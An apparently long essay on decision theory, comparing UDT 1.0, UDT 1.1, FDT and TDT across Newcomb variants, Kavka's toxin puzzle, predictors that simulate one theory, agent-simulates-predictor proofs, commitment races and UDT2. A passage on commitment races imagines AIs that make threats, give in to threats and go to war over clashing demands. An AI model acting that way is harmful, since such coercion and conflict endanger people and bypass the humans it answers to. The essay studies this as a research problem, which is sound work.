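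The commenter was talking about preferences for states of the world, not changes of mind that come from learning something. Someone who wants a diamond and finds out which box it is in will reach for a different box, but still wants the diamond.

This reply has a harsh consequence in the game where one copy must die. Suppose that before looking, the agent cares equally about both copies. Exactly one copy dies under every function, so all four are equally good, and the alphabetical rule selects "always A". Copy 1 then reads its number and returns A, knowing that it will die. By the agent's earlier preferences, this outcome is as good as any other available. But if copy 1 begins to care about itself when it reads the number, it will wish it had tossed a coin. The earlier agent would not have objected to a coin toss, since exactly one copy would still have died.

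Garrabrant suspected that he and the commenter differed only over how to read Wei Dai's problem, in which the agent hears its number before it hears what the game is. He suggested they could both accept that UDT 1.1 is a good theory as long as the input is clearly defined as all the information the agent has not yet received or not yet processed. Everything else the agent knows would be part of the source code of its decision procedure and might change its probabilities, its utilities or both. The commenter agreed, but preferred to say that a different agent has replaced the original, since an updateless agent isn't supposed to revise its probabilities or utilities.

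The agreement makes UDT 1.1 more plausible but less powerful. If copy 1 has already processed its number, the number is part of its source code, and the two copies no longer run exactly the same program. Copy 1 then has no input left, so it can compare only two functions, "return A" and "return B", which puts it in the same position as a UDT 1.0 agent. In Garrabrant's solution to the $10 game, the agent pretends it never saw the number. This works if the other copy pretends too, and both have good reason to because they want the same thing. The agreed statement doesn't say when an agent should pretend.

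### Single outputs and whole policies in later work

The difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 is easy to miss. Diffractor (2024) had to explain it to a reader of *UDT1.01*, a ten-part series of blog posts about a version of UDT that needs less computing power. The reader thought UDT had always worked out the best policy in advance, where a policy is an input-output function that covers every situation the agent might face. Wei Dai joined the discussion and quoted his earlier admission that he had made a similar assumption. He had thought that choosing the best output for each input would somehow produce the best function, because UDT 1.0 takes account of the logical correlations between copies.

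A single output can have effects in situations other than the agent's own, and UDT 1.0 does count these. One of the examples in *UDT1.01* is counterfactual mugging, where Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on tails. The coin lands tails. From a standpoint before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

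1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 10 = 45

so both versions of UDT recommend paying. The agent has nothing to decide on heads, so there is no second output to coordinate with.

Diffractor suggests treating the agent's versions in different situations as players in one large game. If the agent revised its probabilities based on what it saw, each player would care only about its own situation. The player who saw tails would refuse to pay, because the $100 would go to somebody else. An ordinary agent that learns from experience can therefore end up like Garrabrant's copies with different preferences, even without being copied. Updateless players share one utility function, which removes that conflict.

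Sharing a utility function still doesn't guarantee the best result. In a variant of the game with the numbered copies, each copy gets $20 for "B on 1, A on 2" and $10 for "A on 1, B on 2". If copy 1 expects copy 2 to return B, it should return A, and if copy 2 expects copy 1 to return A, it should return B. Both expectations are then correct, but each copy gets $10 instead of $20. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A UDT 1.0 agent can end up in this worse equilibrium, but a UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and picks the $20 one.

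One of Diffractor's examples in the series is Garrabrant, who chooses whole policies. In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a party game in which some players have to hide which team they are on, he refuses to answer questions about his team. If he answered only when he was a villager, his silence would give him away when he was the werewolf, so he stays silent in both roles, even when an honest answer might help him. Another example is close to Wei Dai's problem. Clones of an AI are building something underwater, where radio works badly, and each works out the best overall plan so that they can divide the labour without swimming back to a meeting place.

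However, choosing among whole policies takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent makes one of two possible observations in each of n rounds and has two acts to choose from each time. The agent has about 2^n histories to plan for, and therefore about 2^(2^n) policies to consider. With ten rounds, it has roughly a thousand histories, and the number of policies is more than 300 digits long. The agent also has to know in advance how its surroundings would respond to every policy. Diffractor complains that UDT 1.1, despite its name, depends on a vast amount of information about the world, which the problem description supplies at the start without explaining where it came from.

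No shortcut works in every environment, because for any policy one can imagine a predictor that rewards an agent for following it exactly and punishes every departure. An agent that left that policy out of its search would miss the reward. The agent also cannot foresee everything it might observe. A later post by Diffractor distinguishes *plannable* observations, for which an agent could work out a response ahead of time, from *unplanned* ones, for which it could not or did not. An agent that knew the rules of Wei Dai's game could plan for the number but might well have no plan for learning that Omega had copied it.

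Diffractor responds by assuming a less perverse world and returning to something like UDT 1.0. The algorithm looks for a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, and ignores the coordination between situations that UDT 1.1 was meant to provide. Diffractor expects the result to be pretty good in practice.

The numbered copies roughly illustrate what this kind of search can miss. Suppose a search starts from "always A" and changes one output at a time, keeping any change that raises the payoff. In the original game, it succeeds at once, since changing either output takes the payoff from $0 to $10. In the version with a $20 prize, the result depends on which output it changes first. It finds the $20 policy if it starts with copy 1's output, but if it starts with copy 2's, it reaches "A on 1, B on 2" and stops at $10, because reaching $20 from there would require changing both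 outputs at once.

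## Predictors that respond to the reasoning and not only to the choice

The winnings of the two numbered copies depend only on what the copies return on each input. But if someone pays an agent for the way it reasons, two agents with the same input-output function may receive different amounts of money.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a case of this kind in 1983. An eccentric billionaire offers an agent a vial of toxin that will make it painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If the agent intends at midnight to drink the toxin the following afternoon, he will pay it $1,000,000 in the morning. The agent doesn't have to drink anything to keep the money, which will be in its account hours before the time for drinking comes. If a day's illness is as bad as losing $100,000, the payoffs are:

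| | Intended at midnight to drink | Did not intend to |
|---|---|---|
| Agent drinks | $900,000 | −$100,000 |
| Agent leaves the vial | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Drinking causes only the illness, and the million depends on what the agent intends at midnight. Leaving the vial is therefore better by $100,000 whether or not the agent gets the million. Kavka concluded that a rational agent can't get the money, because it knows it will have no reason to drink in the afternoon, and nobody can intend to do what they know they won't do. David Gauthier disagreed. He thought the agent should do whatever makes its life go best among the acts compatible with its sincere commitments. Once it has intended to drink, leaving the vial is no longer one of those acts, so the agent is comparing $900,000 with nothing.

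People do change their minds, though. Suppose one person sincerely intends to drink from the vial and later decides not to, while her neighbour never intended to drink at all. Neither drinks, but only the first gets the million. Unless the intention itself counts as an output, her million is a side effect in the stricter sense.

FDT's advice depends on how closely intentions follow later choices. Let w be the probability that an agent that will drink intends to at midnight, and v the probability that an agent that won't drink intends to anyway. If these intentions depend on what the agent's function will return in the afternoon, then

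Drink: 1,000,000w − 100,000

Leave the vial: 1,000,000v

FDT recommends drinking if w − v is above 0.1. If Kavka is right that nobody intends what they won't do, v is 0 and the puzzle is close to Newcomb's problem. If sincere intentions often lapse, v may be so close to w that FDT recommends not drinking. By the afternoon, CDT recommends not drinking whatever the values of w and v.

### Problems that depend only on the decision

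While developing timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky defined a class of problems that excludes this complication. He calls a problem *decision-determined* if the only fact about an agent needed to calculate its payoff is what it decides or is disposed to decide. The calculation may also use coin tosses and facts about the surroundings, but not the agent's genes, name or algorithm. Newcomb's problem qualifies. The agent's decision enters the calculation twice, when the predictor fills the box and when the agent takes it.

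Even if everyone who made the same choice had the same outcome, that does not show that outcomes depend only on the choice. In Yudkowsky's example, nearly everybody takes vaccine A and is ill for a week, while the few who take vaccine B are ill for a month. People with a certain gene might be ill for only a day after B, but none of them has tried it. Outcomes would then depend on the gene as well as the choice, but the record would not show it.

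Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem fails the test because his predictor leaves the box empty if she forecasts that the agent will toss a coin. An agent whose coin selects one box gets nothing, while an agent that reasons its way to one box gets the million. The toxin puzzle also fails, because Kavka's billionaire pays for an intention, and Yudkowsky counts only what an agent ends up doing. Yudkowsky recalls a rabbi who avoided a red light by driving through a petrol station. The rabbi thought this was permissible as long as he meant to buy petrol when he turned in and changed his mind afterwards. Yudkowsky's predictors would ignore that intention.

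Yudkowsky and Soares use the looser word "fair" for problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They accept that no theory does best everywhere, because a predictor could reward people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But they say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. In their view, Newcomb's predictor punishes agents for two-boxing and not for following CDT, since she would fill the box for anyone who predictably took one box, whatever their reason.

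The looser definition matters to their argument because the blackmail case, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as evidence for FDT, is not decision-determined under Yudkowsky's stricter one. The stricter definition allows the calculation to use only decisions that the agent actually faces at some point. An agent that would refuse a perfect blackmailer never receives her letter, so the blackmailer's response depends on a decision the agent never faces.

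### A predictor who simulates one theory

*Problematic Problems for TDT* tests the restriction, beginning with an openly unfair case in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who follows TDT. In the next, subtler case, Omega ignores the real agent. It announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, and that it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box.

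A TDT agent reasons that its choice and the simulation's must match, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can follow the same reasoning, conclude that this box is full, and take both boxes to get $1,001,000. If the clear box held nearly $1,000,000, the other agents would get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

In another case, Omega puts $1,000,000 in one of ten boxes, and each agent may take only one box. Omega chooses the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The TDT agent can do no better than choose at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Every other agent works out that all ten boxes tied and takes box 1, which holds the money. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 1%.

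Both cases look fair, since the boxes have the same contents for every agent. One commenter objected that the agents don't have the same information, because all of them except the TDT agent know that they are not the simulation. Another commenter imagined TDT-prime, a program that differs trivially from TDT. If Omega reveals the simulated agent's source code, TDT-prime can see that it is a different program and take both boxes.

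It seems odd that a trivial difference should be worth $1,000. The difference also raises a problem for cooperation. Suppose Alice and Bob are TDT programs whose code differs only in a comment giving the program's name. If Bob can treat Alice as a stranger when Omega has simulated her, he might do the same in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defect. A defender of TDT answered that the situations differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program sees a near-copy of itself, so their inputs mirror each other. In Omega's problem, Alice sees an exact copy of herself and Bob sees a near-copy, so Bob's output needn't match hers. This is a good answer if Omega shows them the code. If Omega says only that it simulated some TDT agent, Bob can't rule out being the simulation, and should take one box.

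The same difficulty arises in game theory when players submit programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that such programs can sustain cooperation, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call his solutions very brittle. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself will defect against a program that differs from it only in a name. They study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing code, and these programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that act alike.

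### When excluding a problem is principled

A variant from the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT* removes the difference in information. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, so followers of each theory have the same chance that Omega simulated one of their own. The average payoffs are:

| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
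| Own theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Own theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT agents take one box and average $500,000. CDT agents take both and average $501,000 (the commenter who proposed the variant gives $500,500, apparently a slip). Yet the table shows that followers of either theory would average $499,000 more if their theory recommended one box than if it recommended both, whatever the other theory recommended. CDT agents average more than TDT agents only because TDT's one-boxing fills the box for CDT agents half the time, and CDT's two-boxing leaves it empty for TDT agents equally often.

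A defender of FDT can therefore say that finishing richest isn't the same as deciding best. But causal theorists have always said that about Newcomb's problem, so the defender needs some further distinction to explain why the reply works here but not there. The obvious distinction is that CDT agents in Newcomb's problem are poor because of their own output, whereas TDT agents here are $1,000 poorer because of somebody else's. That assumes the forecast depends on the agent's output, which is what the two sides dispute.

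Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a more neutral test in a footnote. In a game that punishes anyone who acts like Fiona, their FDT agent, Fiona always loses and Carl, their CDT agent, may win. They propose comparing her result with Carl's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts like Carl, though they don't know how to find the matching game in general. It is easy to find for the problem with one simulation: TDT agents get $1,000,000 when Omega simulates a TDT agent, and CDT agents get $1,000 when it simulates a CDT agent.

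Each agent now faces a simulation of its own theory, which is Newcomb's problem again, so causal theorists won't find the result persuasive. But the comparison shows that whether a theory loses to a rival is a poor measure of it. When Omega simulates a two-boxer, the opaque box is empty for everybody, so nobody can get more than $1,000. A commenter on *Identity and quining in UDT* makes this point about a theory called XDT, which no rival can beat in the problem built around it because nobody can win more than $1,000 there.

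Excluding problems that pay people for the name of their theory seems principled, because the rule protects every theory equally and such problems can't show which choices are good. Calling a problem unfair only because functional decision theory (FDT) does badly on it would be circular.

The harder question is whether a problem is fair if its payoffs depend on forecasts of the agent. Yudkowsky notes that CDT does best in *action-determined* problems, where the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. If only those problems are fair, CDT is the best theory, but if all decision-determined problems are fair, FDT has a strong claim to be the best. Yudkowsky argues for the wider class because it is more realistic. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem can read faces, and Yudkowsky thinks that even a dependence of one part in ten thousand on the agent's disposition makes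 CDT's calculations slightly wrong.

Realism is a reason to widen the class further. Yudkowsky admits that the hitchhiker's fate may depend on how easily he blushes, or on a mistaken belief that he is trustworthy. A driver might also dislike a passenger who visibly calculates before promising to pay. FDT is an input-output account, so a test that leaves out such drivers leaves out exactly the effects FDT can't choose between. Such a test is reasonable for comparing how well theories choose outputs, but it doesn't show that nothing else matters to an agent.

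### An agent that can compute the forecast

More reasoning can also hurt an agent when the predictor responds only to the choice. Gary Drescher described the standard case, "agent simulates predictor". The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run her program and find out what she forecast. Whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more. The predictor can't run the agent, but she can follow this short argument and predict that the agent will take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

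*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two precise versions, one of which follows a model that Vladimir Slepnev published in 2011. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then of $1,000, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the opaque box only if she proves that the agent will take just one box. The agent and the predictor use different axioms, either Peano arithmetic (PA), which covers the whole numbers, or the set theory ZFC, which is stronger and can prove that everything PA proves is true.

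| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs up to a length N | All PA proofs | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a length N | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first version, the agent can't carry out the predictor's search, but it can prove that she will find a proof that it takes one box if and only if it does. It then proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and finds no proof that anything leads to more. In the second, the agent can carry out the predictor's whole search and prove what is in the box. Whatever the result, the first useful proof it finds favours taking both boxes, and the predictor quickly proves that it will take both. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gets the same two results for agents with imaginary devices that answer questions no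 ordinary program can, so limited computing time isn't the only cause of the problem.

One can defend the agent that takes both boxes on the grounds that it has no proof that the predictor is reliable, since PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. But the agent treats the forecast as a fixed fact because it can calculate it. It proves that taking one box would leave it with nothing, and it never finds a proof that taking one box would bring the million.

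Knowing the forecast does no harm by itself. An agent could compute it, ignore it and take one box, and a predictor who could prove this would fill the box. A reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N would leave it with only $1,000. An agent following Slepnev's formal theory can't act on that discovery, because it always uses the first suitable proof it finds.

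The predictor's limits can also produce a side effect in the stricter sense. Suppose two agents would make the same choice on every input, and both take one box. The predictor leaves the box empty when she can't prove anything, so the agent with simple reasons gets the million, while the one whose calculation is too long for her to follow gets nothing.

### Commitment races

Slepnev also described a game in which the agent's ability to predict the other player gives that player bargaining power. As *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes it, a human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate her each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number it wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the agent works out the human's number and writes 10 minus that number. A human who expects this will write 9, leaving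 the agent with 1.

A predictor who shares her forecasts can have similar control over an agent. *Embedded Agency* points out that she can choose which of several consistent forecasts to announce. If an agent would go left on hearing "left" and right on hearing "right", she can make it go either way and still be correct.

Kokotajlo (2019) generalises the danger in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents that look only at the expected consequences of their acts, and don't care how a situation came about, give in to credible threats and make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other does.

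A commitment influences anyone who learns about it before making their own, and an agent can learn about it by prediction, even before it is made. Thinking carefully about what the other side will do is therefore risky, because the agent may discover a commitment and then give in to it. If the other side can predict this, it has a reason to make the commitment. The agent does better to commit early, while it still knows little.

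But two agents that both commit in ignorance may choose incompatible demands. If both players in Slepnev's game bind themselves to write 9, they get nothing. Even moderate demands can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial intelligences (AIs) that each resolve to punish bullies but use different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

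Kokotajlo isn't certain that this is a big problem. People mostly avoid such disasters because they have reputations to protect and find it hard to make binding commitments. He expects both restraints to be weaker for AIs that can rewrite their own code. One objection is that such agents would see the disaster coming. He replies that the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to see it.

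*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that an agent should not simulate the other party until it has made its own commitment. That stops the agent from adapting to a threat, but it doesn't stop both sides from writing 9. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the weaker claim that the proposal could keep a small overlap between the two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

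Commitments can also help. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes an AI that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. Two such AIs can trust each other. The AI would not cooperate with an agent that cooperates with everybody, even though that agent would have cooperated with it. The group also warns that several parties that can make credible commitments could lock in incompatible demands.

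### Choosing what program to become

In all these cases an agent might gain by changing how it deliberates, but the theories discussed so far usually let it choose only what to do at the end. Wei Dai's UDT2 lets it choose while it is still deliberating. The agent's program, S, contains a module that keeps improving its estimates of mathematical facts it hasn't proved. At regular intervals, S interrupts the module and evaluates, for every possible program T, what would follow if S, on receiving input X, became T at time t, when the interruption ends. It picks the T with the highest expected value and returns T's output for X. One candidate lets the module run for another period and then repeats the evaluation.

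This could solve the problem for the agent that simulates its predictor. At an early interruption, the agent can compare a program that takes one box without computing the forecast with a program that computes the forecast and acts on it. If the predictor can follow both programs, the first is worth $1,000,000 and the second $1,000. But the agent needs good enough estimates to see this before it computes the forecast.

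Vladimir Nesov immediately objected that UDT2 is only a special case of the original UDT, in which every output has the form "turn into program T at time t". In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the output can be any string Y, including an instruction to replace the program. A commenter later repeated the objection and said there should also be a "UDT2.1", which would choose a mapping from inputs to such instructions, as UDT 1.1 does for ordinary outputs.

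Nesov seems right about the form of the theory, since UDT2 still values only outputs and what follows from them. But a longer list of outputs gives the agent new options. An agent that would otherwise simulate an unhappy man for an hour before answering can become a different program before it starts. The man's suffering then follows from an output and is no longer a side effect of the agent's procedure. This new label reflects a change in what the agent controls. Likewise, if Kavka's billionaire judges intentions by reading the agent's program at midnight, "become a program that will drink" is an output worth $900,000.

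Enlarging the outputs can't do this for everything. S has to run for a while before its first interruption, and any loss this causes is the same whichever program S then becomes, so it doesn't affect the choice, just as Omega 1's torture of the simulation doesn't. Interrupting sooner would reduce the loss, but S would have worse estimates of each program's value, and whoever wrote S has already fixed the time of the first interruption.

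However, an effect can depend on the agent's choice even if it comes before that choice. If a predictor filled a box last week according to which program she expected S to become, her forecast depends on the choice of T, and UDT2 counts it. But S would have taken some steps whichever T it picked, and UDT2 can't choose between the effects of those steps.

Becoming another program is also a commitment, so UDT2 lets an agent enter a commitment race but doesn't specify when the agent should stop thinking. Two UDT2 agents could each decide at their first interruption to become a program that always writes 9, and both would get nothing.
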